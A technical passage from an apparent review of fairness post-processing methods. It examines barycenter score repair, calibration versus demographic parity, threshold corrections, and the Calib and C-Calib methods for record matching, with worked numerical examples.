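Some of these distances are calculated from very few people. One dataset has 1,225 applicants, about 94 of them aged 25 or under. Medina-Olivares and colleagues kept a fifth of the data for testing, which would include about five young defaulters if young applicants default at the overall rate. They also point out that the penalty doesn't guarantee any particular gap at any particular threshold.

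### When regression and classification are the same problem

Suppose accepting someone who defaults costs a lender $y$, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs $1-y$. Without a fairness requirement, the cheapest policy is to accept everyone whose chance of repaying is at least $y$. At $y=0.8$, a default costs four times as much as a missed good loan, so the lender accepts only applicants who are at least 80% likely to repay. The most accurate regression therefore gives the best decisions at every threshold.

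According to Divol and Gaucher's *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024), Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen proved in 2023 that the same holds under demographic parity if the lender may use group membership. The lender computes the most accurate fair regression, which is the barycenter score, and applies the threshold $y$ to it. No other policy with equal acceptance rates across groups costs the lender less.

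The reason is that parity requires the lender to accept the same share of each group. Raising that share slightly adds people at the same rank in every group. Their average chance of repaying, weighted by group size, is the barycenter score at that rank, so the lender does best to continue until this average drops below $y$. If A and B are equally large and their scores are true chances of repaying, then at $y=0.7$ the lender accepts the top quarter of each group. The last person accepted from A has a 65% chance of repaying and the last from B has a 75% chance, which average 70%. A single threshold of 0.7 on the corrected score therefore accepts the same people as thresholds of 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B on the original score.

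### When the lender can't use the group

Without the group, this equivalence can fail. Suppose a lender knows only which neighbourhood each applicant lives in:

| Neighbourhood | Group 1 | Group 2 | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 30 | 0.9 |
| East | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| South | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| West | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |

Each group has 50 people, so parity means accepting the same number from each. North is worth accepting but contains ten more people from group 2 than from group 1, and adding either East or South restores the balance. At $y=0.4$, the lender gains 0.1 from each applicant accepted from East or South, so it adds South, which has 30 people to East's ten. At $y=0.6$, it loses 0.1 on each one, so it adds East instead. People in East are therefore refused at the lower threshold but accepted at the higher one. No single score can produce both policies, because anyone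 who scores at least 0.6 also scores at least 0.4.

Divol and Gaucher call a problem *nested* if everyone the best fair policy accepts at one threshold is also accepted at every lower threshold. They proved for two groups, assuming the predictions don't clump, that the best fair regression gives the best fair decisions at every threshold exactly when the problem is nested. The problem is always nested if the lender may use group membership. When the problem isn't nested, thresholding the best fair regression still accepts both groups at equal rates, but at some threshold another fair policy costs less.

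Their formula for the best policy shows how the reversal happens. The lender accepts a person with features $x$ if

$$\eta(x)\ge y+\kappa\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the chance of repaying and $\Delta(x)$ measures how much more typical the features are of group 1 than of group 2. The lender chooses $\kappa$ at each $y$ to equalize the acceptance rates. In the example, $\Delta$ is 1 in East and one third in South. A $\kappa$ of 0.2 works at $y=0.4$ and a $\kappa$ of −0.2 works at $y=0.6$, so the requirement for people in East falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while the lender's threshold rises.

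The formula also shows that a policy without access to the group still depends on an estimate of it. Applicants in East and South are equally likely to repay but get different decisions because of who lives there. Divol and Gaucher proved that if the original predictions are unfair and nobody's features determine their group, any score that reaches parity without using the group must change the order of people within a group. The barycenter score, which uses the group, keeps that order. Banning use of the group can therefore cause the kind of unfairness between similar people that the ban is meant to prevent.

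### Turning regression into many classifications

Agarwal and colleagues solve fair regression with classification tools. They scale the outcome to lie between 0 and 1 and restrict predictions to a grid of levels. For each level, they ask whether the prediction should reach it, and they assign a loss to each yes-or-no answer.

A yes at a given level means that the prediction is at least that level. If someone's true outcome is 0.6 and the levels are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, raising the prediction from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the squared error from 0.1225 to 0.01, so a yes at 0.5 reduces the error by 0.1125. Raising the prediction again to 0.75 increases the error to 0.0225, so a yes at 0.75 adds 0.0125. The error of any prediction is the error of predicting 0 plus the changes from all the yes answers, so minimizing the sum of those changes minimizes the error. Demographic parity becomes a limit on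 the gap in yes rates at each level. With $N$ levels, rounding changes the loss by at most $1/N$ for the losses considered in the paper.

They solve this problem by repeatedly training a classifier that can penalize errors differently on each example and has no fairness constraint of its own. The solution may be a random choice among several trained models. All the answers about a person must come from one prediction, so a yes at 0.75 requires a yes at 0.5. Off-the-shelf classifiers may not meet this requirement, although methods that train by gradient descent are easy to adapt. Divol and Gaucher consider the joint minimization "an open and challenging problem". Solving each level separately would be easier, but the solutions combine into one regression only when the problem is nested.

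### Parity against calibration

A lender that sets interest rates from a score needs it to be calibrated. If the score is calibrated within each group, averaging over all the scores in group $g$ gives

$$E[S\mid G=g]=E\big[P(Y=1\mid S,G=g)\mid G=g\big]=P(Y=1\mid G=g).$$

The mean of a calibrated score in each group therefore equals that group's repayment rate. Demographic parity requires equal means, so a score can satisfy both calibration and demographic parity only if the groups repay at the same rate.

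By the same argument, the threshold-averaged gap is never smaller than the difference between the groups' mean scores. If 60% of A and 50% of B repay, every calibrated score has a threshold-averaged gap of at least 0.10. Better data can't reduce this minimum. A perfect predictor has a gap of exactly 0.10, and so does one that ignores differences within each group and gives everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.5.

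If the two groups are the same size, full repair gives both a mean score of 0.55. A lender that prices loans from the repaired score then charges group A for more defaults than it has and group B for fewer. The lender could instead use the calibrated score for pricing and the repaired score only to accept or refuse applicants, but interest rates would still differ between the groups.

Equal repayment rates don't guarantee parity either. The scores that run from 0.2 to 0.8 in A and from 0 to 1 in B can both be calibrated, with half of each group repaying, and the gap is still 0.10. Repairing the scores breaks calibration, because the member of A whose score rises from 0.7 to 0.767 still has a 70% chance of repaying. The lender could get both parity and calibration here by blurring B's scores until their distribution matches A's, but this loses information about B.

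### When correcting thresholds helps and when it harms

Setting a different threshold for each group is simpler than repairing the whole score, and many lenders will do that instead. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested this in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer and agricultural lending, health care and education. Two of the eight use the same law school data. Narla measures the gap between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions across groups.

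Counting each model on each dataset as one case, the correction reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 0.05. The failures among the 14 seem to be mostly measurement problems. Four came from data with tiny groups, such as a test set with seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. With groups of fewer than 30 people left out, the correction reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure was a random forest that had memorized its training data, and Narla had chosen the thresholds on that same data. With thresholds chosen on separate data, its gap fell from 0.235 to 0.007 instead of rising to 0.363.

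The evidence that correction does harm when the initial gap is small is weaker. The three increases were from 0.005 to 0.016, from 0.009 to 0.031 and from 0.018 to 0.019. A gap that starts at half a percentage point can hardly fall, so chance alone is likely to produce some increases. Narla's advice to measure the gap before correcting it is sensible, but these four cases don't show that correcting gaps below 0.05 does harm.

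The consumer loans also show why a gap at one threshold is a poor basis for that decision. One model predicted default for under 4% of borrowers in every income quartile, so its gap was only 0.024 and it counted as nearly fair, even though it flagged the poorest quartile 2.8 times as often as the richest. After the correction the ratio was 0.97, but the model flagged about 40% of every quartile, twice the actual default rate of 20%. The fairness constraint may not explain all of that increase, because the correction also replaced the model's preset threshold with thresholds that maximize balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight. Narla didn't test that change without the constraint, so the study can't separate the two effects.

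## Scores crowded near 0 and 1: what changes in the correction

The worked examples in the last section mostly used scores spread evenly along the scale, but real classifiers' scores are often distributed differently. In *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, Moslemi and Milani (2024) note that scores often crowd near 0 and 1 in record matching, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same person or thing. They still correct these scores with the barycenter method from salary prediction, and assume that each group's scores have a continuous distribution over the whole interval. A few idealised examples show how much the correction depends on that assumption.

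### A perfect classifier

Suppose a classifier is always right, so every yes case scores 1 and every no case scores 0. Groups A and B have 100 people each, with 10 yes cases in A and 20 in B. The barycenter averages the two groups' scores at each rank, counted here from the bottom:

| Rank in own group | Score in A | Score in B | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 81 to 90 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
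| 91 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both groups end up with 80% at 0, 10% at 0.5 and 10% at 1. The people at ranks 81 to 90 are "no" cases in A and "yes" cases in B, so ten of A's 90 "no" cases rise to 0.5 and ten of B's 20 "yes" cases drop to 0.5. Jitter determines which ten move in each group, because the original scores are tied.

Before the correction, every threshold above 0 accepts 10% of A and 20% of B, so the threshold-averaged gap in acceptance is 0.10. The classifier makes no mistakes, so the gaps in true and false positive rates are 0. The correction changes all three:

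- The acceptance gap falls to 0.
- Thresholds above 0.5 now accept all of A's yes cases but only half of B's. A gap of 0.5 over half the thresholds averages 0.25.
- Thresholds up to 0.5 accept ten of A's 90 no cases and none of B's. A gap of 0.111 over half the thresholds averages 0.056.

Every threshold now misclassifies ten of the 200 people, and this 5% error rate is the lowest any method could achieve under demographic parity. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives a formula for the lowest possible error rate. When perfect prediction is possible, that rate depends only on the groups' sizes and outcome rates.

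Unequal outcome rates cause all of this damage. If both groups had 20 yes cases, their scores would already have the same distribution and the correction would change nothing, however crowded the scores were. Crowding affects whose scores change and by how much. If B's scores were A's scores plus 0.10, moving everyone by 0.05 would close the gap. With the crowded scores here, a tenth of each group moves by 0.5 and everyone else's score stays the same.

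AUC, a standard accuracy check, falls only from 1 to 0.99, because the ten demoted yes cases tie with ten of the 170 no cases. But a score of 0.5 now means a certain no in A and a certain yes in B.

### Where to put the people in the middle

Parity doesn't require the middle score to be 0.5. Any shared value would give the groups the same distribution, and 0.5 is simply the value that minimizes the squared change. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) minimizes the average absolute change instead. By that measure every value from 0 to 1 is equally good here, since raising the middle score moves ten people in A further and ten people in B less far. The choice matters a great deal for the error rates:

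| Middle score | Average gap in true positive rates | Average gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.111 |

With the middle score at 1, demographic parity and equal opportunity both hold, so the 0.25 gap in true positive rates comes from using squared error, and parity alone doesn't force it. Parity does force the 5% error rate, which is the same in every row.

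The method of Xian and colleagues outputs labels, so the distribution shared by both groups has only two possible values, 0 and 1. In this example, any acceptance rate from 10% to 20% gives the minimum error if it is the same for both groups. Someone who needs only decisions can choose within that range whether to have more missed yes cases or more false ones. In record matching, for example, a false match can merge two people's records, while a missed match leaves a duplicate.

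Another option is to correct the scores only partly, as *FairPOT* (2025) does to balance fairness against accuracy. The partial repair of Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues moves each score a chosen fraction of the way to the barycenter, which can leave many decisions unchanged when scores are crowded near 0 and 1. Halfway repair puts A's ten people at 0.25 and B's ten at 0.75. The gap in acceptance rates, averaged over thresholds, halves to 0.05, but a lender using any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.75 would accept exactly the same people as before. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender would still accept twice as many people from B as from A.

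### Ties

The barycenter formula assumes the scores have a density, so without jitter it fails badly on the perfect classifier. In A, 90% of the group scores at or below the no cases' score. The score at the 90% quantile is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the formula gives all 90 of A's no cases a score of 0.5. B's scores don't change. At thresholds up to 0.5, everyone in A and 20% of B now pass, and the threshold-averaged gap rises from 0.10 to 0.45.

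The barycenter still exists in this case, but group A's "no" cases all have the same score and need two different new ones. A formula that depends only on group and score can't assign both. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues assume that at least one group's scores have no clumps of identical values. That isn't enough, because a clump in the other group may still need splitting.

Jitter splits the clump at random. Moslemi and Milani jitter only the reference scores that they use to estimate each group's distribution, while Chzhen and colleagues also jitter the score being corrected. Jittering only the reference scores doesn't separate people whose scores are exactly tied. In the example, about half of B's jittered reference scores near 1 are above 1 and half are below. All 20 yes cases in B still score exactly 1, so they fall in the middle of that cluster and get the same new score, which is about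 1 or about 0.5 depending on the random draw. A's scores stay roughly where they were, and the gap remains about 0.10 either way. Neural networks that report scores to many decimal places may produce few exact ties, which would reduce this problem.

The size of the jitter matters too. Moslemi and Milani's worked example uses normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Adding noise of that size to the scores of the people being corrected would reverse the order of 0.99 and 0.999 about 45% of the time, even though the odds of a yes are 99 to 1 at the first score and 999 to 1 at the second. The 0.00001 that Chzhen and colleagues suggest is safe for that pair, but it would reverse the order of 0.999998 and 0.999999 about 45% of the time.

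So no fixed amount of jitter is safe for every model. The jitter has to be smaller than the informative differences between scores in the cluster. A simpler solution is to sort people by score and break exact ties at random.

Xian and colleagues also add noise to break up clumps, and they prove a limit on how much accuracy this loses. With two labels and a calibrated score, the error rate rises by at most twice the average size of the noise added to each label's probability. Very small noise therefore barely reduces accuracy, but the correction still depends on chance. Redrawing the noise could give a yes to a different ten people in B with a score of 0.5. This random choice is only among people with the same score. *Reranking individuals* describes a worse kind of randomness in a common correction for equalized odds, which picks the decisions to reverse at random within a group, so someone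 with a very high score can lose a yes while someone with a lower score keeps theirs.

### A tiny gap that decides the whole ranking

Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a 0.001 chance of fraud and everyone in group B a 0.01 chance. Only thresholds between those two values separate the groups, so the gap averaged over all thresholds is 0.009. But an investigator who works down a list sorted from highest score to lowest will check everyone in B before anyone in A.

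Becker and colleagues propose a second measure that would detect this. It weights each threshold by how many people have that score, which is the same as using a randomly chosen person's score as the threshold. If the groups are equally large, half of these thresholds are at 0.01, where the rule flags all of B and none of A, and half are at 0.001, where it flags everyone. The average gap is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the groups scored 0.1 and 0.9, because this measure depends only on the order of the scores.

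The choice of weights can change which error looks more unequal. Becker and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict high incomes in census data, where most scores are low. With equal weight on every threshold, the average gap between women and men was 0.161 in true positive rates and 0.118 in false positive rates. When thresholds were weighted by how many people had scores near them, the gaps were 0.107 and 0.164.

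*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) takes the opposite view, that a fairness measure should change when the scale is stretched. It draws a comparison with income inequality, where the size of a difference matters and not just who has more. Each view suits a different use. An insurer that covers 1,000 against fraud would expect to lose 1 on a person in A and 10 on a person in B, and a measure based on order can't capture that difference. For the investigator's list, only the order matters. The two measures agree when the whole population's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so any difference between them comes from crowding.

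### Averaging scores or log-odds

Many classifiers compute log-odds first and then convert them to a score, so an analyst could apply the barycenter correction on either scale. The choice makes little difference in the middle of the interval, where averaging 0.4 and 0.5 gives 0.450, and averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 0.449. It matters more near the ends. For 0.99 and 0.999, averaging the scores gives 0.9945, which implies a 0.55% chance of a no, while averaging the log-odds gives a score of 0.9968, which implies a 0.32% chance.

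Both versions achieve parity and put people in the same order, so a shortlist would be the same. They can give different results when someone uses the score as a price or compares it with a fixed threshold. If the original scores are true probabilities, averaging the scores is better. Among equal numbers of people with chances of 0.99 and 0.999, the expected share with the yes label is 0.9945, which is also the single prediction with the lowest expected squared error or log loss (a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities).

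Scores of exactly 0 and 1 are worse, because their log-odds are infinite. An analyst has to clip them first, say to 0.001 and 0.999, and the result can depend on that arbitrary choice. Suppose A makes up 80% of the population in the perfect-classifier example. Averaging scores puts the middle group at 0.2. Averaging log-odds puts it at 0.016 if scores are clipped to 0.001 and 0.999, but at 0.00025 if they are clipped to 0.000001 and 0.999999. This problem arises because log-odds stretch the ends of the score range to infinity, which doesn't happen with salaries.

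### Equalizing only the means

With salaries, adding a constant to every prediction in a group was enough to equalize the means. Doing the same with the perfect classifier would mean adding 0.05 to every score in A and subtracting 0.05 from every score in B. A's yes cases would then score 1.05 and B's no cases −0.05, which are not probabilities. Clipping these scores to 1 and 0 leaves means of 0.145 in A and 0.19 in B, so almost half of the original gap remains. The threshold-averaged gap rises from 0.10 to 0.135, because at thresholds up to 0.05, everyone in A is now accepted but only a fifth of B.

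The barycenter never has this problem, because an average of scores between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. A transformation designed for probabilities avoids it too. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, looked for the scores that equalize the groups' means with the least log loss. If the original score is $r$ and the group is known, the new score is

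$$r'=\frac{1+\mu-\sqrt{(1+\mu)^2-4r\mu}}{2\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the same for everyone in a group. A positive $\mu$ lowers scores and a negative one raises them (at $\mu=0$ the score stays the same). The result always lies between 0 and 1, and people keep their order within their group.

For the perfect classifier, $\mu$ is −1.1 in A and 1.1 in B. The scores of no cases in A rise from 0 to 0.091, those of yes cases in B drop from 1 to 0.909, and all other scores stay the same. Both groups now have a mean score of 0.182, and the ranking remains perfect because every yes case scores above every no case. But a threshold of 0.5 still accepts the same people, and the gap in acceptance rates, averaged over all thresholds, rises to 0.164.

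Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests on four datasets. Their method generally traded off accuracy against gaps in mean scores at least as well as the alternatives, and could reach smaller gaps. Some other methods could reduce gaps in actual decisions more than theirs could, particularly on census income data.

Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, multiply each predicted probability by a correction factor, chosen so that the probabilities still add up to 1. If the change is measured by KL divergence, a common choice and one of several options, and each person's group is known, the parity correction multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same number. This can't move a score of exactly 0 or 1, and the theory requires every predicted probability to stay above some positive minimum.

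If the perfect classifier's scores are first clipped to 0.001 and 0.999, the correction multiplies the odds in A by about 100 and divides those in B by about 100. This raises the low scores in A to about 0.091 and lowers the high scores in B to about 0.909, almost the same as with the method of Wei and colleagues. Clipping to within a millionth of 0 and 1 would require a factor of about 100,000 but give nearly the same scores. Alghamdi and colleagues treat the score as the probability of a yes, so equal means guarantee equal acceptance rates if each decision is drawn at random with that probability, but not if a fixed threshold is used.

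### Overconfident models

Scores can crowd near 0 and 1 because the cases are easy or because the model is overconfident. If only 80% of the people who score 0.99 have the yes label, the crowding is partly due to overconfidence, which distorts any correction that treats scores as probabilities. Xian and colleagues recommend recalibrating such scores within each group before correcting them, although they didn't test how much this helps. They proved that, with two labels, using imperfect scores raises the error rate above the fair minimum by at most twice the average error in the scores. An average error of 0.02 therefore adds at most four percentage points to the error rate.

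Recalibration would move that cluster from 0.99 to 0.80, where averaging scores and averaging log-odds give more similar results. It wouldn't break any ties, because people in the same group who had the same score before would still have the same score afterward. It also requires true labels from each group.

### Few cases at the top

In salary prediction, a small error in estimating someone's rank has a small effect. An error of one percentage point changes the fair salary of 64,000 by about 300. With the perfect classifier, the same error can move someone's score from 0 to 0.5. Crowded scores violate both density conditions behind the accuracy guarantee of Chzhen and colleagues, because the density is too high inside the clusters and too low between them, but their fairness guarantee still holds.

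Sampling error alone can create a middle group. Suppose 20% of both groups are yes cases, so the perfect classifier's scores need no correction. An analyst estimates the distributions from 100 people in each group and draws 17 yes cases in A and 23 in B. A difference at least that large occurs in about a third of such pairs of samples. The correction then lowers about a quarter of B's yes cases to 0.5 and raises 7% of A's no cases to 0.5.

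A larger sample reduces this error, even without labels. The size of the smallest group usually limits how far the error can fall, and Xian and colleagues suspect that too little data was the main reason their own corrections didn't fully close some gaps. Checking true positive rates is harder because only labelled yes cases count. The smallest test set that Moslemi and Milani use has 91 pairs of records, about 14 of them true matches. If three of those belonged to the smaller group, one missed match would change its true positive rate by a third.

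## Record matching: a test of regression methods on crowded scores

A hospital that merges two patient databases must find records that describe the same person. Matching software scores each pair of records between 0 and 1, and the hospital merges the pairs above a threshold. A false match combines two patients' histories and can lead to the wrong treatment, so a high threshold is safer. *Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* (Moslemi, 2024) contrasts this with a no-fly list, where a low threshold finds more of the people on the list but also stops some innocent passengers.

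Users therefore apply very different thresholds to the same score, and most scores lie near 0 or 1. Moslemi and Milani tested how well the barycenter correction from salary prediction works under these conditions.

### Seven benchmarks and five matchers

The study uses seven public benchmarks, none of which records a protected characteristic. The researchers followed earlier work and formed the groups from whatever fields the records had:

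| Benchmark | Test pairs | True matches | A record is in the minority if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 91 | 15.4% | the beer's name contains "red" |
| iTunes-Amazon | 109 | 24.8% | the genre includes "Dance" |
| Fodors-Zagat | 190 | 11.6% | the restaurant type is "Asian" |
| Walmart-Amazon | 2,049 | 9.4% | the product is a printer |
| Amazon-Google | 2,293 | 10.2% | the manufacturer is Microsoft |
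| DBLP-ACM | 2,473 | 18.0% | an author has a female name |
| DBLP-Google Scholar | 5,742 | 18.6% | the paper appeared in the VLDB Journal |

Only DBLP-ACM has groups related to gender, and it uses names as a proxy. Comparing red beers with other beers is a reasonable way to test how a correction handles two score distributions, but it doesn't measure how matchers treat people.

Each case is a pair of records, and the researchers count a pair as minority if either record belongs to the minority. Suppose a tenth of the people in a database are in the minority and the software pairs records at random. Then 1% of pairs have two minority records and 18% have one, so nearly all minority pairs are mixed. Mixed pairs are rarely true matches, because two records of the same person normally list the same gender. Counting them therefore lowers the minority's acceptance rate even if the matcher never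 makes a mistake. Moslemi had earlier counted only pairs with two minority records, on the grounds that a filtering step removes mixed pairs before scoring.

All five matchers are neural networks. DeepMatch uses pretrained word representations, and HierMatch extends it by aligning words across different fields. HierGAT is a graph-based network, while DITTO and EMTransform adapt pretrained language models.

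### Gaps that depend on the threshold

Moslemi and Milani measure unfairness with the threshold-averaged gap, and for equalized odds they add the gaps in true and false positive rates. They also report gaps at single thresholds, which can be much larger or smaller than the average:

| Matcher and benchmark | Gap in | At 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.95 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMatch, Amazon-Google | true positive rates | 14.0% | 1.35% | 3.38% | 4.40% |
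| HierMatch, DBLP-ACM | acceptance rates | 0.05% | 4.85% | 3.49% | 3.89% |
| HierGAT, Amazon-Google | true positive rates | 11.3% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 15.0% |

Someone who checked DeepMatch only at a threshold of 0.5 would conclude that it was nearly fair. Comparing the groups' AUCs can also miss gaps at individual thresholds. Moslemi found that raising the threshold did not consistently widen or narrow the gaps. On Amazon-Google, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 cut HierMatch's gap in true positive rates from 33% to 11% but increased DeepMatch's from 17% to 21%.

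Some of this variation comes from very few records. On Fodors-Zagat, one matcher's gap in true positive rates rises from 0 at a threshold of 0.1 to 5.3% at 0.5 and 15.8% at 0.95. The test set has only 22 true matches, and the two nonzero gaps equal 1/19 and 3/19, after rounding. They are consistent with a majority group that has 19 true matches, of which the matcher misses one at 0.5 and three at 0.95, and a minority group that has three, all of which it finds. Larger benchmarks such as Amazon-Google, which has about 234 true matches in its test set, are better evidence.

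### Calib: aligning whole groups

Calib applies the barycenter procedure from salary prediction to a set of unlabelled pairs. In one example, the set has six minority pairs and nine majority pairs. A new majority pair scores 0.34, which puts it sixth from the top of the majority list, next to a score of 0.31. The corresponding position in the minority list is fourth, with a score of 0.46. The pair's adjusted score is 0.4 × 0.46 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.37.

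Calib nearly eliminated the gap in acceptance rates. In one case, the average gap fell from 8.90% to 0.09%. But Moslemi and Milani calibrated on the same test pairs they evaluated. Within that set, Calib gives both groups nearly the same list of scores by construction, so only rounding and jitter can leave a gap. The result confirms that the procedure works as designed, but doesn't show how well it would work on new pairs. Calibrating on the pairs being evaluated is still realistic, because someone who merges two databases often has all the pairs in advance and needs no labels to correct their scores.

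Calibrating on training pairs instead could fail almost completely, and in one case it reduced a gap only from 13.84% to 13.80%. This is probably because a neural network fits its training pairs closely, so their scores are more extreme than those of new pairs. Narla's random forest had a similar problem when its thresholds came from data it had memorized. Moslemi and Milani assume that the calibration pairs and the new pairs come from the same distribution, and leave larger shifts to future work.

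Even without a shift, the amount of calibration data matters. An earlier version of the paper gives an upper limit on the remaining gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of calibration pairs. As with the salary method of Chzhen and colleagues, that rate holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For a single set, cutting the limit to a quarter takes sixteen times as many pairs, rather than the four times needed on average.

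Calib's effect on error rates was inconsistent. For HierGAT on Amazon-Google, the average gap in true positive rates rose from 14.97% to 26.15%. The sum of the true positive and false positive gaps rose from 19.50% to 30.92%, so almost all of the increase was in true positive rates. Calib ignores the true labels, so it can do the same damage here as with the perfect classifier when the groups have unequal shares of matches. Moslemi and Milani write that the minority's rates started lower, and that Calib raised them while lowering the majority's. If so, the gap can only have grown because the minority's rates overtook the majority's.

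The researchers report that AUC never fell by more than about one percentage point. On Amazon-Google, DeepMatch went from 89.02% to 88.11% and EMTransform was essentially unchanged. But AUC for the whole dataset is a weak check on this kind of harm. A small minority contributes few of the comparisons between matches and non-matches, so its true matches can fall far in the ranking without much effect on the overall AUC.

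Moslemi had earlier used the partial repair method of Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. It cut HierMatch's gap in true positive rates on Amazon-Google from 17.6% to 8.0%. The reported gaps didn't change in 5 of 16 combinations of matcher and benchmark. The largest loss of AUC was 2.4 points, for DITTO on Walmart-Amazon. Choosing how far to move the scores also requires true labels, which a new matching project may not have.

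### C-Calib: aligning within predicted labels

An analyst with true labels could aim for equalized odds by aligning the groups' scores separately for true matches and non-matches. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) used this kind of alignment during training on a Dutch dataset. Aligning the scores of whole groups reduced the gap in acceptance rates to 0.006 but left a gap of 0.26 in true positive rates. Aligning them within each true class reduced the gap in true positive rates to 0.024 but left the acceptance gap about as large as in the uncorrected model.

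C-Calib replaces the missing true labels with predicted ones:

1. Find the two clusters of scores in the calibration set and put a dividing point halfway between their centres.
2. Label every calibration pair, and the new pair, as a match if its score is at or above the dividing point and as a non-match otherwise.
3. Discard the calibration pairs whose predicted label differs from the new pair's.
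4. Apply Calib to the pairs that remain, weighting the groups by their shares of those pairs.

The first step uses mean shift, an algorithm that places a window around each score, moves it to the average of the scores inside, and repeats until the window stops moving. Windows move towards dense areas, so with crowded scores they collect near 0 and 1. If they settle at 0.04 and 0.96, the dividing point is 0.50. The crowding makes the barycenter correction erratic, but here it separates likely matches from likely non-matches without any labels. Salary predictions with a single peak would not provide such a dividing point.

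In the example with 15 pairs, the dividing point is 0.57. The new pair, at 0.34, counts as a non-match, which leaves six calibration pairs from the majority and three from the minority. It ranks third of six, which corresponds to second of three in the minority, where the score is 0.39. The adjusted score is two thirds of 0.31 plus one third of 0.39, or about 0.34. Calib raised this pair's score to 0.37, but C-Calib hardly changes it.

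For HierGAT on Amazon-Google, C-Calib cut the average gap in true positive rates from 14.97% to 6.24%. The equalized odds total fell from 19.50% to 7.39%, so the false positive part fell from about 4.5% to 1.2%. Moslemi and Milani found that C-Calib reduced both measures much more reliably than Calib. They also highlight a fall from 0.30% to 0.13% for DITTO on the beer data, but that test set has only about 14 true matches. If one group had seven of them, moving a single score by 0.012 would change the result by that much.

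### What wrong labels do to the guarantee

The researchers' bound on the gap that C-Calib leaves depends on the sample size and on how often the predicted labels are wrong. More calibration data makes the alignment more precise but doesn't correct the wrong labels.

A direct calculation shows how much wrong labels can matter. For each group $g$, let $e_g$ be the larger of two shares: the share of true matches that the dividing point labels as non-matches, and the share of predicted matches that are false. If the alignment within predicted matches is exact, the gap in true positive rates at any threshold is at most

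$$e_A+e_B.$$

This is because alignment makes the share of predicted matches that pass a threshold the same in both groups, and the share of a group's true matches that pass differs from that share by at most $e_g$.

The gap can reach this limit. Suppose A's predicted matches are ten true ones scored 0.9 and ten false ones scored 0.6, while B's are twenty true ones scored 0.9. Neither group has any other true matches, so their true positive rates start out equal at every threshold. C-Calib aligns the two lists of twenty, which raises A's false matches to 0.75 and lowers ten of B's true matches to the same score. Thresholds above 0.75 and up to 0.9 now accept all of A's true matches but only half of B's. C-Calib creates this gap within one cluster, as Calib can across the whole distribution. The gap is 0.5, which is the limit because half of A's predicted matches are false.

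### Decisions at the dividing point

C-Calib also has a limitation that no amount of data can remove. It cannot move a score across the dividing point between predicted matches and predicted non-matches, except when jitter pushes a score near that point across it. The method averages only scores at or above the dividing point for a predicted match, and only scores below it for a predicted non-match, so the average stays on the same side.

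Someone who uses the dividing point as the decision threshold therefore accepts the same pairs before and after the correction, so the gaps in acceptance, true positive and false positive rates at that threshold don't change. Moslemi and Milani describe the dividing point as a tuning parameter, not a decision threshold. But a user who sees two clusters is quite likely to put the threshold halfway between them.

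How much this matters depends on where the gap comes from. Take two cases in which the average gap in true positive rates is 0.20 and the dividing point is 0.5:

- All of A's true matches score 0.7 and all of B's score 0.9. If the groups are the same size, C-Calib moves both to 0.8 and the gap disappears.
- Of 100 true matches in each group, 70 in A and 90 in B score 1. The rest score 0, as do all the non-matches. C-Calib changes nothing, and the gap stays at 0.20.

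In the first case, the matcher gives A's matches lower scores but still finds them all. In the second, it misses more of A's matches. C-Calib can fix only the first kind of gap. When scores crowd close to 0 and 1, a large gap must come mostly from missed matches, because two groups that both score near 1 differ only over a narrow range of thresholds.

The results for HierGAT on Amazon-Google need the same caution. The original gap at a threshold of 0.5 was 13.5%. If the dividing point was close to 0.5, a user who set the threshold there would still have had a gap of about that size, even though the average gap over all thresholds fell to 6.24%.

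Using true labels to build the correction would relax this restriction, but only partly. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that builds a separate adjustment for each true class and uses a new case's predicted label to choose between them. In the second case above, the adjustment for matches would be built from all true matches, including those the matcher missed. If it split ties at random, 20 of B's 90 matches with a score of 1 would drop to 0.5. A's 30 missed matches would stay at 0, because they are predicted to be non-matches and would get the adjustment for that class. The average gap would halve to 0.10, but only because the scores of B's matches would fall.

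### How far the scores move

Moslemi and Milani looked for the fair score with the smallest average absolute change from the original. The barycenter minimizes squared change instead, so it does not give that score when one group is larger, as was also the case for Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues.

Suppose the minority makes up a share $p$ of all pairs, and the groups' scores differ by $d$ at some rank. The barycenter moves minority pairs by $(1-p)d$ and majority pairs by $pd$, so the average absolute change at that rank is

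$$p(1-p)d+(1-p)pd=2p(1-p)d.$$

Moving only the minority's scores changes scores by $pd$ on average. With a minority of 10%, the barycenter therefore causes 1.8 times as much absolute change as necessary. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* gives the general rule that the Wasserstein-1 barycenter is the target that minimizes absolute change. For two groups of unequal size, this is the larger group's distribution.

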